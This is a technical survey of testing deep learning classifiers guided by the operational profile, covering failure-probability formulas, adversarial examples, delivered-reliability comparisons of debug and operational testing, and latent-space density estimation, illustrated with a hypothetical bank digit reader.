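# Deep learning test generation guided by the operational profile

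## Operational profiles, failures and adversarial examples

Testing guided by the operational profile focuses software tests on the inputs that users are likely to send. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system will receive in a given use. Engineers developed the idea in the 1980s for conventional programs, and around 2020 a few research groups began to adapt it to deep learning models. Most methods for testing neural networks instead look for any input that makes the network fail, whether or not a user would ever send it, and researchers judge these methods by the number of failures found. Finding more failures does not necessarily make a network more reliable in use, so it matters whether a profile-guided method removes the failures that hurt users most or only finds more of them.

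### A digit reader and its users

Most of the models at issue are classifiers, which take an input, such as an image, and output one label from a fixed list. A deep learning classifier is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. Suppose a bank uses such a network to read handwritten digits from payment forms. The input is a small greyscale image of one character, the output is a digit from 0 to 9, and the network fails whenever the output differs from the digit the customer wrote. Testers use a procedure called an oracle to decide what the customer wrote. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes failures from the oracle's judgements about them, because an oracle can miss real failures and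 flag good answers.

An operational profile lists every kind of input with its probability. The bank's customers, for example, do not write all ten digits equally often. Amounts of money contain many zeros, so a plain 0 might appear in 40 percent of the images and a 7 with a bar through its stem in 3 percent.

The engineer John Musa introduced the operational profile. In *The Operational Profile*, Musa (1996) traced it to a book he and two colleagues published in 1987, which used it to make tests realistic and to let reliability measurements reflect that realism. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) turned it into a procedure in which testers select test cases in proportion to the profile's frequencies, log the execution time between failures, and continue until a statistical model shows, with the desired confidence, that failures per hour have dropped to the target.

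A finished profile can be quite short. In *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering (SRE) Maturity Model*, Musa (1999) printed an eleven-row profile for Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. An answered voice call to a subscriber without a pager has probability 0.18, a fax call 0.15, adding a subscriber 0.0005, and recovery from a hardware failure 0.000001. Fax calls therefore got 15 percent of the test cases. Musa also took account of how critical an operation was, which matters for rare operations like recovery from a hardware failure. In the *Handbook of Software Reliability Engineering* (1996), Musa and four co-authors recommended that engineers build such a table by listing the types of customer, then the types of user, then the system's modes, and finally its functions and operations.

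Each input to an image classifier such as the digit reader is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The operational profile is therefore a probability density over that space rather than a set of rows, and a few interviews with customers are not enough to specify it.

A profile also describes a particular use of a program. Two people can run identical software while only one of them keeps encountering inputs that trigger a fault, which is why Zhao calls reliability user-specific. Machine learning papers, by contrast, usually report accuracy. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes accuracy as the proportion of correct answers on a fixed dataset, and that dataset may look nothing like what users send.

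### Failure probability as a weighted sum

Failure probability per input is the chance that the system errs on an input drawn from the operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines it for classifiers as the integral, over the input space, of the profile's density multiplied by a function that is 1 where the classifier is wrong and 0 where it is right. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives the same definition for discrete inputs.

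For images the integral is hopeless to compute directly. Zhao and colleagues therefore cut the input space into *m* small regions and rewrite it as a sum:

λ = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₘfₘ

Here λ is the failure probability per input, pᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in region *i*, and fᵢ is the local failure probability, meaning the probability of an error given an input in that region. The formula is exact, so any inaccuracy in λ comes from estimating pᵢ and fᵢ.

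Three invented regions for the bank's digit reader show what the weights do:

| Region | Probability in use | Local failure probability | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zeros | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Sevens with a bar | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| Light digits on dark paper | 0.00001 | 0.90 | 0.000009 |

Real regions would be far smaller than these. If the reader makes no errors anywhere else, λ is 0.007009, or about seven errors per thousand digits. A tester who wanted failures would choose the dark paper, where nine tests in ten fail. Yet a perfect repair of that region would lower λ only to 0.007, a change no customer could notice. Halving the errors on plain zeros, where 99 tests in 100 pass, would lower λ by 0.002, more than two hundred times as much.

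A bank in a country where most people write 7 with a bar might use the same network. If barred sevens make up 12 percent of the digits there and plain zeros 31 percent, λ rises to about 0.015, more than double its previous value, even though the network's weights are unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues tried the calculation on a toy problem from Siemens Mobility, with points of two classes scattered over a square divided into a 250 by 250 grid of cells. The plain average of the local failure probabilities was 0.0030. Weighting by the profile raised it to 0.0049, because the classifier erred mainly along the boundary between the classes, which ran through the densest part of the profile. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, weighting lowered the average from 0.107 to 0.037, using only the 170,000 most probable cells. In both cases they estimated the profile from the dataset itself,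 assuming it was a random sample of future use. The results illustrate the calculation and should not be taken as measurements of a real system's reliability.

λ concerns a single input. A ten-digit account number needs ten correct readings in a row, and at λ = 0.007 the chance of that is about 93 percent if errors are independent, which they probably are not when one hand wrote all ten digits.

The p's describe which demands arrive and how often, while the f's separately cover variation within one demand. Conventional programs often don't need the f's. In Zhao's example, a programmer can make a calculator ignore spaces, so that it returns the same answer to "17+25" however the user spaces it. Nobody can yet enforce that a deep learning model gives the same answer for two images of a 7 that differ only by faint noise.

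### Adversarial examples and norm balls

An adversarial example is an input that the model gets wrong even though it is close to one the model handles correctly and has the same true label. For example, a network that correctly reads an image of a 7 may output 2 after the pixels are changed too faintly for a person to notice. The word "adversarial" suggests an attacker, but a dirty scanner can also produce such an image.

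Closeness is usually defined by a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a starting image. The distance is normally the largest change to any one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the radius is 0.1, the ball contains every image in which no pixel differs from the starting image by more than 0.1. Even with only three permitted values per pixel, the ball around a 28-by-28 image would contain 3⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 375 digits. The image at the centre is the test seed, the existing input around which a tester generates new ones.

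Norm balls are popular partly because no one has to label the new images by hand. If the ball is small enough, every image inside it shows the same digit as the seed. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) supports this with an observation from earlier work on real image datasets. Images with different true labels lay at least some minimum distance apart, and half of that distance was typically three to seven times the radius that researchers use.

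*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes two things a tester might want to know about a ball. For security, the concern is whether the ball contains any adversarial example, since an attacker needs only one. For reliability, the useful figure is the proportion of the ball that fails. Local robustness is therefore the share of inputs in the ball, weighted by local probability, that the model labels correctly, and the f of a region is one minus its local robustness. Correctness here must be judged against the true label, because a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly stable, as Dong and colleagues note, but still unreliable.

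### Latent spaces and generative models

Pixel values are a poor guide to what an image shows. Shifting a 7 two pixels to the left changes the pixels along its edges, but a person would still call it the same 7. A latent space is a low-dimensional space of features into which a trained encoder maps each input, so that nearby positions tend to represent similar shapes and styles. For the MNIST digits, Zhao and colleagues used an eight-dimensional latent space in place of the 784 pixels.

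A generative model can turn positions in such a space into new images. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compare three kinds as sources of tests:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a latent vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from it. Training also pushes the latent vectors towards a simple known distribution, such as a bell curve, and this makes the space smooth.
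- A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator, which turns random vectors into images, with a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. Each network improves against the other. The images are often more realistic than a VAE's, but training is less stable.
- A diffusion model learns to undo noise. During training, noise gradually drowns each image and the network learns to reverse the process; afterwards it can start from pure noise and arrive at a new image, guided in some models by a text description.

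A small step in latent space can change the style or pose of a whole image. This lets testers reach inputs far outside any small norm ball around the original image, but they can no longer assume that the original label still applies. Maryam and colleagues show one generated image that depicts a different digit from the one intended and another that depicts no digit at all. Testers call an input valid if it belongs to the task's domain and has a label people can agree on. The first image is therefore a valid input with the wrong expected label, and the second is an invalid test.

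### The 2021 proposal

In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) combined the operational profile with the search for adversarial examples. They argued that existing methods ignored the profile and so were likely to waste the testing budget on adversarial examples that were unrealistic or that users would rarely meet. They wanted testers to look for operational adversarial examples, which have a relatively high chance of occurring in use.

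Other researchers had already called for natural adversarial examples, which only have to be realistic. Operational adversarial examples are a subset of these, and many natural examples fall outside it. Light digits on dark paper are genuine handwriting, so an adversarial example among them may look entirely natural. It is still not operational for the bank, because only one in a hundred thousand of the bank's digits is written that way.

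The proposal sets no threshold for "relatively high". A single image in a continuous space has probability zero, so the definition has to apply to regions. The Liverpool group expected to know the profile only at that level, as a probability for each small ball of inputs. Within a ball, they substitute naturalness, a score of how realistic an image looks, for probability. This is a little awkward because the paper argues that natural and probable are different things. The substitution seems safer within a ball than across the whole input space, since the images in a ball differ only in small details, but it is still an assumption.

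They also leave out deliberate attackers, arguing that a probability distribution over inputs is a poor model of what an attacker will do. That seems right, since a forger picks an input because the network fails on it. The input's frequency therefore depends on the network's faults and would change with every repair. As a result, the bank can't use a low λ to judge its risk of fraud.

The method itself is a loop of five steps:

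1. Learn the operational profile and assemble a dataset that follows it. The training data may not serve, because developers normally collect it in balanced classes so that the model does well on all of them.
2. Sample test seeds from this dataset, with weights that favour inputs both common in use and likely to fail.
3. Search around each seed for adversarial examples, keeping the changes natural.
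4. Retrain the model on what the search has found, again with the profile in view.
5. Assess delivered reliability, the reliability in use that remains after testing and repair. If it falls short, use the result to adjust the sampling and the search, and go back to step 2.

Operational testing, which draws inputs at random from the profile, is slow to find failures, while debug testing looks for inputs likely to fail, regardless of how probable they are in use. The second and third steps of the loop compromise by looking for likely failures while taking the profile into account. To speed up the search, the Liverpool group would follow the gradient of the loss, the direction in which changes to the pixels increase the network's error fastest.

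The group proposed this design without experiments. For future work, they left building the steps, joining them and comparing the whole with existing methods. They hoped to reach the same reliability with significantly fewer test cases, which is a much harder standard than a count of failures. Several of them later built and tested parts of the loop as hierarchical distribution-aware (HDA) testing, described in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022).

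The sections below start with older work on when finding more failures does not improve reliability. They then follow the order of the loop: estimating the profile, choosing seeds, local search and its generative alternatives, retraining, and assessment. They end with simulators and language models, whose inputs are not single images.

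## When finding more failures does not deliver more reliability

Most defects in widely used software almost never trouble anyone. Ed Adams documented this at IBM in a study published in 1984. He took nine of the company's most widely used products, including operating systems, compilers and database systems, went through several years of failure reports, and worked out how often users met each defect. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, averaged his figures over the nine products:

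| Mean time before one user meets the defect | Share of defects | Share of the failures users see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column follows from the other two, because a group's share of the failures is proportional to its share of the defects divided by the mean time. Defects that a user would meet less than once in 1,500 years accounted for 61.6 percent of the fixes but only 2.9 percent of the failures, while those a user would meet at least once in five years accounted for 1.4 percent of the fixes and 53.7 percent of the failures.

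The figures are four decades old, but people still rely on them because few other collections of failure reports also record how much the software was used. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that IBM had usage data because it charged customers by machine usage.

Cobb and Mills calculated that the next fix found by testing according to use would lengthen the mean time to failure 21 times as much as the next fix found by coverage testing, which tries to exercise every part of the code. Mills (1993), in *Zero Defect Software*, got a factor of about 30 from the same data. Both calculations assume that coverage testing is as likely to find a rare defect as a common one. They also compare the effects of single fixes, ignoring how many tests it takes to find each defect.

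In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) report a related pattern from two releases of a large commercial system. Almost all the faults found before release were in modules that later showed almost none in operation. Testers may have worked hardest on those modules, but Fenton and Neil had no records of testing effort to check this. In that system, at least, a high fault count in testing did not indicate that a module would fail in use.

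### Delivered reliability as a sum

Researchers had mostly compared testing methods by the chance that a set of tests would produce at least one failure. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) instead compared them by how often the program would still fail in use after testers had fixed the faults the tests exposed.

They divide a program's failing inputs into failure regions, each of which a single fix removes. A region's failure rate, q, is the chance that one input in use falls in it, and its detection rate, d, is the chance that one test does. Every input in a failure region fails, unlike the plain zeros or barred sevens of the bank's digit reader, which the network usually reads correctly. The q's of all the regions therefore add up to λ, the failure probability per input.

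For a single region, one test misses with probability 1 − d, and T independent tests all miss with probability (1 − d)ᵀ. If they all miss, the region stays in the program and contributes q to its failure probability. If any test hits, someone fixes the region and it contributes nothing. Its expected contribution after testing is q(1 − d)ᵀ, and adding up over m regions gives the expected failure probability that remains:

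E = q₁(1 − d₁)ᵀ + q₂(1 − d₂)ᵀ + … + qₘ(1 − dₘ)ᵀ

A test that lands in one region cannot land in another, so the events are not independent. The sum is still correct, because expected values add even without independence.

The regions must be disjoint, or some failing inputs would count twice. The oracle must be perfect, so that no failure in testing goes unnoticed. Every tester must also respond to a given failure with the same fix, which removes the whole region and adds no new failures. However, according to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most failures to an earlier attempt to fix something else, and Mills estimates that at least 15 percent of fixes made in debugging create a new failure. Frankl and colleagues conceded that uniform, perfect fixes were unrealistic for many programs. They kept the assumption so that other effects would not hide the differences between testing methods.

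In operational testing, the tests come from the same distribution as use, so d equals q for every region. If the program has only one region, debug testing is better exactly when its d is larger than q. If the two kinds of test differ in cost, so that the same budget buys either T₁ debug tests or T₂ operational tests, debug testing is better when dT₁ exceeds qT₂, provided both rates are small. For example, if a debug test costs a tenth as much as an operational test, debug testing is better when d exceeds a tenth of q.

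With many regions, debug testing is sure to be at least as good as operational testing if d is at least as large as q in every region. Frankl and colleagues suspect that most testers who trust debug testing assume this, and they call it a very strong assumption.

### Three testers and one program

Suppose the digit reader has one common failure region with q = 0.001, perhaps a popular way of writing 7 that it reads as 1. It also has 100 rare regions with q = 0.0000001 each, such as digits written in light ink on dark paper. Before testing, λ is 0.00101, and the common region accounts for 99 percent of it.

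A debug tester looks for failures anywhere and has a detection rate of 0.0005 for every region, which is half the common region's failure rate but 5,000 times a rare region's. An operational tester draws inputs from the profile. A guided tester uses the profile to search where inputs are common, and has a detection rate of 0.05 for the common region and 0 for the others.

| Tester | Regions removed by 1,000 tests | Failure probability left after 1,000 tests | Left after 10,000 tests |
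|---|---|---|---|
| Debug | 40 | 0.00061 | 0.0000068 |
| Operational | 0.64 | 0.00038 | 0.00001 |
| Guided | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

These figures are averages. Under debug testing, each region survives 1,000 tests with probability 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so the tester removes 39 percent of the regions and 39 percent of the failure probability. Under operational testing, the common region survives with probability 0.37, and the rare ones almost always survive. The guided tester is almost certain to remove the common region and removes no others.

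The debug tester removes more than sixty times as many regions as the operational tester but delivers a less reliable program. Frankl and colleagues call an extreme version of this the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing failures with apparent success while the program hardly improves.

The example also gives context for the factors of 21 and 30. The average operational fix lowers λ almost 100 times as much as the average debug fix. But the average operational test lowers λ only 1.6 times as much as the average debug test, because most operational tests find no failures.

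Counting failing tests would be even less informative than counting regions. Suppose all three testers wait until the end to fix anything, as developers usually do when the fix is to retrain a network. The debug tester and the guided tester would then each have about 50 failing tests, with all of the guided tester's coming from one region. Yet after the fixes, the debug tester's program would fail about 60 times as often in use as the guided tester's.

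The result reverses after roughly 9,200 tests, when the debug tester's program becomes the more reliable one. The guided tester can never bring the failure rate below 0.00001, the combined rate of the 100 rare regions, while the debug tester keeps removing regions of both kinds. The gain is small, about three failures per million inputs by 10,000 tests.

Testers could not predict the crossing, because it depends on which unknown failure regions are left. Frankl and colleagues also describe programs with three classes of failure region, where debug testing is better for a short run of tests, operational testing for a longer one, and debug testing again for a very long one.

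### Dividing a fixed detection rate

The debug and guided testers have almost the same total detection rate, 0.0505 and 0.05, so they differ mainly in where they spend it. Frankl and colleagues worked out the best way to divide a fixed total K among the regions. They imagine moving a little of the detection rate from region 1 to region 2 and differentiate the remaining failure probability with respect to the amount moved. The move helps when

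q₁(1 − d₁)ᵀ⁻¹ < q₂(1 − d₂)ᵀ⁻¹

Each side measures the value of a little extra detection in that region, given that the other tests may already have found the failure. At the best division, moving some of the total from one region to another does not help, so the two sides are equal for any two regions that both receive some of it.

If there is only one test, the exponent is zero, so the comparison is between q₁ and q₂, and all of K should go to the region with the highest failure rate. With more tests, the tester has probably found that region already, and some of K is more useful in other regions. As T grows without limit, the best detection rates all approach K/m, an equal share for each region. For any number of tests, no region should get a higher detection rate than a region with a higher failure rate.

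For the digit reader, with K = 0.05, the guided tester's division is the best possible for up to 180 tests. With 1,000 tests, the best division gives the common region a rate of about 0.0096 and each rare region a rate of about 0.0004. Four fifths of the total rate goes to rare regions, and the remaining failure probability is about 0.0000067. With 10,000 tests, the best rates are 0.0014 and 0.00049, close to the debug tester's even spread.

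At 1,000 tests, the guided tester does about 50 percent worse than the best division, while the debug tester does about 90 times worse. Concentrating on the common region does little harm here because the rare regions together contribute so little to the failure probability. If there were 10,000 rare regions instead of 100, together they would contribute as much as the common one, and the guided tester would leave half the original failure probability.

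Frankl and colleagues describe the fixed total as artificial. Real testers cannot shift detection rates at will, and they do not know the q's. In hierarchical distribution-aware testing, for example, testers can choose which seeds to search around, but they do not know whether common failure regions lie nearby.

### A case in which debug testing wins

Frankl and colleagues also looked for a program in which operational testing is more likely to find a failure but debug testing delivers better reliability. Their program has 20 subdomains, which are groups of inputs from which the debug tester takes equal numbers of tests. Each subdomain contains one failure region. One region has a failure rate of 0.001 and a detection rate of 0.05 within its subdomain. The other 19 each have a failure rate of 0.0001 and a detection rate of 0.00001.

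After 400 tests, the operational tester has a 69 percent chance of having seen a failure, compared with 64 percent for the debug tester. Yet the debug tester's program is more reliable on average, with a failure probability of 0.00226 compared with 0.00250 for the operational tester's. Any failure the debug tester finds is almost certainly in the largest region, whereas the operational tester may have fixed a small one.

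Debug testing's lead doesn't last. After about 1,318 tests, both methods are at 0.00193. After 10,000, operational testing has reduced the figure to 0.0007, while debug testing is still at 0.0019 because it has found practically none of the small regions. Frankl and colleagues admit that the case looks contrived and that the difference is slight. Like the guided tester above, the debug tester does well early by concentrating on the most common failure, then stops improving.

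The case for debug testing is stronger when a program already fails very rarely. Operational tests of such a program almost never fail, so they give developers little to fix. A tester with a good idea of where the remaining failures are may still find them. However, Frankl and colleagues warn that the tester's idea may be wrong, and that debug testing cannot show how reliable the program has become.

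### The spread behind the average

E is an average over all possible outcomes of testing, but a single project gets only one. After 1,000 operational tests, there is a 63 percent chance that the digit reader no longer has its common failure region, which leaves a failure probability of about 0.00001. Otherwise the region remains and the program fails on about one in a thousand inputs. No version of the program has a failure probability near the average of 0.00038. Under debug testing, the chance that the region is gone is only 39 percent.

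A customer may care more about reaching a required level of reliability than about average reliability. Frankl and colleagues give an example with one large failure region, which has a failure rate of 0.01, and five small ones at 0.001 each. The target is a failure probability of at most 0.01, and the budget is six tests. To reach the target, testers must find either the large region or all five small ones.

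Six operational tests reach the target 5.8 percent of the time. The debug tester runs one test in each of six subdomains and has a 1 percent chance of hitting the large region. If the other five tests are certain to hit the small regions, debug testing always reaches the target. If each has a 70 percent chance, it reaches the target 17.6 percent of the time. Even at 50 percent, a hit rate that still takes excellent intuition, it does so only 4.1 percent of the time. That is less often than operational testing, although debug testing still has the better average (0.0124 against 0.0144) and is almost sure to find at least one failure.

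Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, add a further source of variation. Testers choose tests based on experience with similar programs, but the program they are testing may contain different faults, so a detection rate is an average over many programs. They illustrate the risk with two invented methods. The first leaves an average failure probability of 0.01 but has a 4 percent chance of leaving more than 0.025. The second has a worse average, 0.015, but exceeds 0.025 in fewer than one in a thousand programs. A buyer who cannot accept a failure probability above 0.025 should prefer the second method.

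The same applies to profile-guided testing, because its detection rate of 0.05 depends on an estimate of the profile. If the estimate wrongly treats the common way of writing 7 as rare, the detection rate for those 7s may be close to zero, and the digit reader will be no better after 1,000 tests. An operational tester avoids this risk by drawing real inputs from the bank.

### Rare failures that do great harm

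Frankl and colleagues say in a footnote that they judge the importance of a failure region only by how often it makes the program fail, and that the consequences of failure can vary greatly from one defect to another. Accounting for those consequences can overturn the whole ranking.

Suppose a failure in the digit reader's common region costs the bank one euro, while a failure in any rare region costs 10,000 euros. Multiplying each q by its cost gives every region the same expected loss, 0.001 euros per input. After 1,000 tests, the debug tester has removed 39 percent of the expected loss, the guided tester 1 percent, and the operational tester even less.

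Some industries are concerned almost entirely with very rare failures. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, a figure that excludes software faults. No feasible amount of operational testing would reveal such a rare failure.

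Frankl and colleagues suggest applying their results separately to each level of severity, so that testers would never weigh a catastrophic failure against a minor one. Mills, otherwise a strong advocate of testing by frequency of use, would test some critical conditions with probability 1, however rarely they occur. In each case someone has to judge which conditions are critical. A profile learned from a collection of images contains only frequencies, so testers of a deep learning model would have to judge the severity of failures themselves.

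### Failure regions in a neural network

Frankl and colleagues treat a program as a function whose output depends only on the current input. An image classifier with fixed weights usually meets this assumption, though interactive software often doesn't. The problem with deep learning arises when someone fixes a failure.

Frankl and colleagues avoid the term "the fault" even for ordinary programs, because a failure region depends on the fix. Two teams may fix the same failure with different changes and so remove different sets of failing inputs. Developers of neural networks usually retrain the network on the failures, so they can't point to a changed line as a programmer can. Which other failures the retraining removes depends on the choice of examples and the length of training, among other things.

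Nobody can therefore know in advance how many regions a set of failures represents. Fifty adversarial examples made from barred sevens may represent a single region if the network learns to ignore the bar. If it only memorises each image, they may represent fifty regions, and the fifty fixes might barely improve reliability for customers.

The independence of the tests is also doubtful. A gradient-guided search chooses each new image based on the last, so its steps are not separate draws with a constant detection rate. It makes more sense to count the whole search around one seed as a single test that uses more resources, and to compare methods given the same amount of computing and labelling.

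Retraining is most likely to violate the assumption that fixes add no failures. In the 1998 model, a change counts as a fix only if every input that fails afterwards also failed before. Retraining adjusts weights that the network uses for all its inputs, so training on sevens may cause it to misread a 1 that it used to read correctly. The section on retraining covers measurements of how often this happens. For the digit reader, repairing all 100 rare regions lowers λ by only 0.00001, so the entire gain is lost if the retrained network misreads one more input in every 100,000.

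## Learning where operational inputs are dense

The first stage of HDA testing finds common inputs by estimating a density, which measures how closely inputs cluster around each point. Counting how often each image occurs would not work, because the bank will probably never scan exactly the same image twice. Huang and colleagues later combine the density with a fragility indicator to choose test seeds.

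### Features and pixels

A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 numbers, and no dataset is large enough to show how densely images fill a space with that many dimensions. Huang and colleagues therefore split the input distribution into two levels. The global distribution describes how common each combination of features is in the latent space of a VAE, and the local distribution describes how likely each pixel variation is for fixed features. For the digit reader, plain zeros would be more common than barred sevens in the global distribution, and a faint speckle on a zero would be more likely than a heavy one in the local distribution.

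The two levels combine by the usual rule for total probability:

p(x) = ∫ p_local(x | x in R(z)) · p_global(R(z)) dz

Here x is an image, z is a point in the latent space, and R(z) is the region of pixel space containing all the images that share the features z encodes.

In practice, Huang and colleagues replace R(z) with the norm ball around a seed, and the local probability with image quality scores. The first replacement is rough. Two photographs may have the same features but different background textures, so they share a z but lie far apart in pixel space. The probability of R(z) then covers much more than the ball around either photograph.

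### From images to a density

Huang and colleagues first train a VAE on the training images, giving equal weight to reconstructing the images accurately and to keeping the latent distributions close to a standard Gaussian. The trained encoder then maps each image to a small Gaussian in the latent space, with centre μ and spread σ, rather than to a single point.

The last step is a kernel density estimate, which places a bump, the kernel, on every data point and averages the bumps. The width of a bump is its bandwidth. An adaptive estimate lets the bandwidth vary from point to point, and Huang and colleagues simply use the spread that the encoder gives for each image. For n images, the density at z is

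p(z) ≈ (1/n) [K(z − μ₁; σ₁) + … + K(z − μₙ; σₙ)]

where K(u; σ) is the height of a Gaussian with spread σ at distance u from its centre.

Suppose the latent space has one dimension and the training set has three images: two zeros centred at 0 and 0.5, and a seven centred at 3, all with a spread of 0.5. Halfway between the zeros, at z = 0.25, each zero's bump is 0.704 high and the seven's adds almost nothing, so the density is 1.408 / 3, or 0.47. At z = 3 only the seven contributes, so the density is 0.798 / 3, or 0.27. The density is higher between the zeros because two of the three training images lie close together there.

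Reducing the seven's spread to 0.1 makes its bump five times as tall and raises the density at z = 3 to 1.33, which is higher than the density at the pair of zeros. The seven still accounts for only a third of the total probability, but that third is packed into a narrower interval. In eight dimensions, a bump with a fifth of the spread in every direction would be 5⁸, or about 390,000, times as tall.

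Statisticians usually widen the kernels where data are sparse, so that isolated points don't stand out. A VAE instead learns a spread that reflects how much noise in the latent vector the decoder can tolerate and still rebuild the image. An unusual image with a small spread could therefore get a high density.

### Checking the latent space

Huang and colleagues compared the encoder with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that keeps the few directions along which the data vary most. They used five image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and CelebA (faces). For each collection, both methods used the same number of dimensions.

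They then grouped the compressed images by proximity and compared the groups with the true classes. One of their scores, homogeneity, is 1 if every group contains a single class and 0 if the groups carry no information about class. They also measured reconstruction loss, which is based on the squared difference between original and rebuilt images.

| Dataset | Latent dimensions | Homogeneity, PCA | Homogeneity, encoder | Loss, PCA | Loss, encoder |
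|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 0.508 | 0.566 | 44.1 | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 0.520 | 0.601 | 55.6 | 23.7 |
| SVHN | 4 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.085 | 0.105 | 188.2 | 168.4 |
| CelebA | 32 | 0.092 | 0.150 | 764.9 | 590.5 |

The encoder does better than PCA on every dataset, but on SVHN both scores are close to zero. Knowing an image's group removes only about 1 percent of the uncertainty about which digit it shows. Huang and colleagues want the latent space to place images with similar semantic features close together, but for SVHN those features evidently don't include the digit. The encoder has only four numbers to describe each photograph, and it may have used them for the brightness and colour of the wall, which affect far more pixels than the digit does.

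A density over brightness and colour could still be useful, since lighting is also part of an operational profile, but it cannot show whether sevens are common. The grouping method detects compact clusters, so it might miss classes arranged in other shapes. Even so, a score of 0.011 does not support calling the space semantic.

Huang and colleagues checked the density by drawing 1,000 points from it, decoding them into images and comparing these with the training data. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and covariances of features that a pretrained network extracts from each set of images. Lower values mean a closer match. On MNIST the distance was 0.395, compared with 13.7 for points drawn uniformly from the latent space. On SVHN the distances were 0.961 and 141.

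Uniform sampling is an easy baseline to beat because it also picks points far from any real image. A harder baseline would have been sampling from the normal distribution that the VAE's training pushes encoded images toward.

The scale of these distances is also puzzling. In a later experiment in the same paper, SVHN adversarial examples are at a distance of 91 from their seeds, though the two are almost indistinguishable. Images decoded from just four numbers could hardly score 0.961 on the same scale. For grey images, Huang and colleagues took the features from a VAE instead of the usual pretrained network. If they also did so for colour images in this check, it mainly shows that the sampled latent vectors resemble those of the training set, and is weak evidence of how realistic the images look.

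### Training data as a stand-in for the profile

The density describes only the training set. To treat it as an operational profile, Huang and colleagues assume that the training data represent future inputs, and they leave shifts in the distribution to future work. This assumption often fails. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* that developers tend to balance the classes when they expect the profile to change or do not yet know it. *DistXplore* (2023) adds that tests which follow the training distribution miss valid inputs outside it.

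If the testers know how often each class occurs in use, they can correct the density by giving the images unequal weights:

p(z) ≈ w₁K(z − μ₁; σ₁) + … + wₙK(z − μₙ; σₙ)

The weight of an image is the expected share of its class in use, divided by the number of training images in that class. Suppose the bank's training set contains equal numbers of all ten digits, but 40 percent of the digits on its forms are zeros and 5 percent are sevens. The correction then multiplies the contribution of every zero by 4 and that of every seven by 0.5. With invented densities for three places in the latent space, this gives:

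| Place in latent space | Density, balanced classes | Density, bank's classes |
|---|---|---|
| Typical sevens | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Typical zeros | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| Zeros with a slash | 0.008 | 0.032 |

With balanced classes, a tester would start with the sevens. With the bank's frequencies, even slashed zeros come before typical sevens.

This correction leaves the mix of styles within each class unchanged. If most people who wrote the training digits did not put a bar through their sevens, barred sevens will look rare however many sevens the bank receives. The correction also works only if the classes are distributed differently in the latent space, because otherwise the weights cancel out and the density stays the same. On SVHN, where the groups contain almost no information about the digit, correcting the class frequencies might change very little.

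MNIST shows that much of a density can come from something other than class frequency. It contains roughly equal numbers of each digit, yet Dong and colleagues found that its weights were very uneven, while those for CIFAR-10 were flatter. Zhao and colleagues report that weighting by the estimated profile moved the average local failure probability on CIFAR-10 only from 0.238 to 0.234, whereas on MNIST it cut the average by about two thirds. The unevenness on MNIST must come mostly from how often a style recurs within a class and how tightly the encoder packs it, neither of which is evidence of what the bank's customers write.

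### Density at a point and probability of a region

The failure probability λ depends on the probabilities of regions. For a small region, this is roughly the density multiplied by the volume. In the Siemens toy problem, Zhao and colleagues multiplied the density at the centre of each grid cell by the cell's area, 0.000016. Because all the cells were the same size, cells with higher density also had higher probability.

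Density is misleading when less dense regions greatly outnumber dense ones. A standard Gaussian is densest at its centre in any number of dimensions. In one dimension, 68 percent of samples fall within a distance of 1 from the centre. In eight dimensions only 0.18 percent do, because there is so much more space further out. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 28, the square root of 784. The density at the centre is about 10¹⁷⁰ times the density at that distance, but in practice a sample would never fall near the centre. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives the general rule that this gap in log density grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

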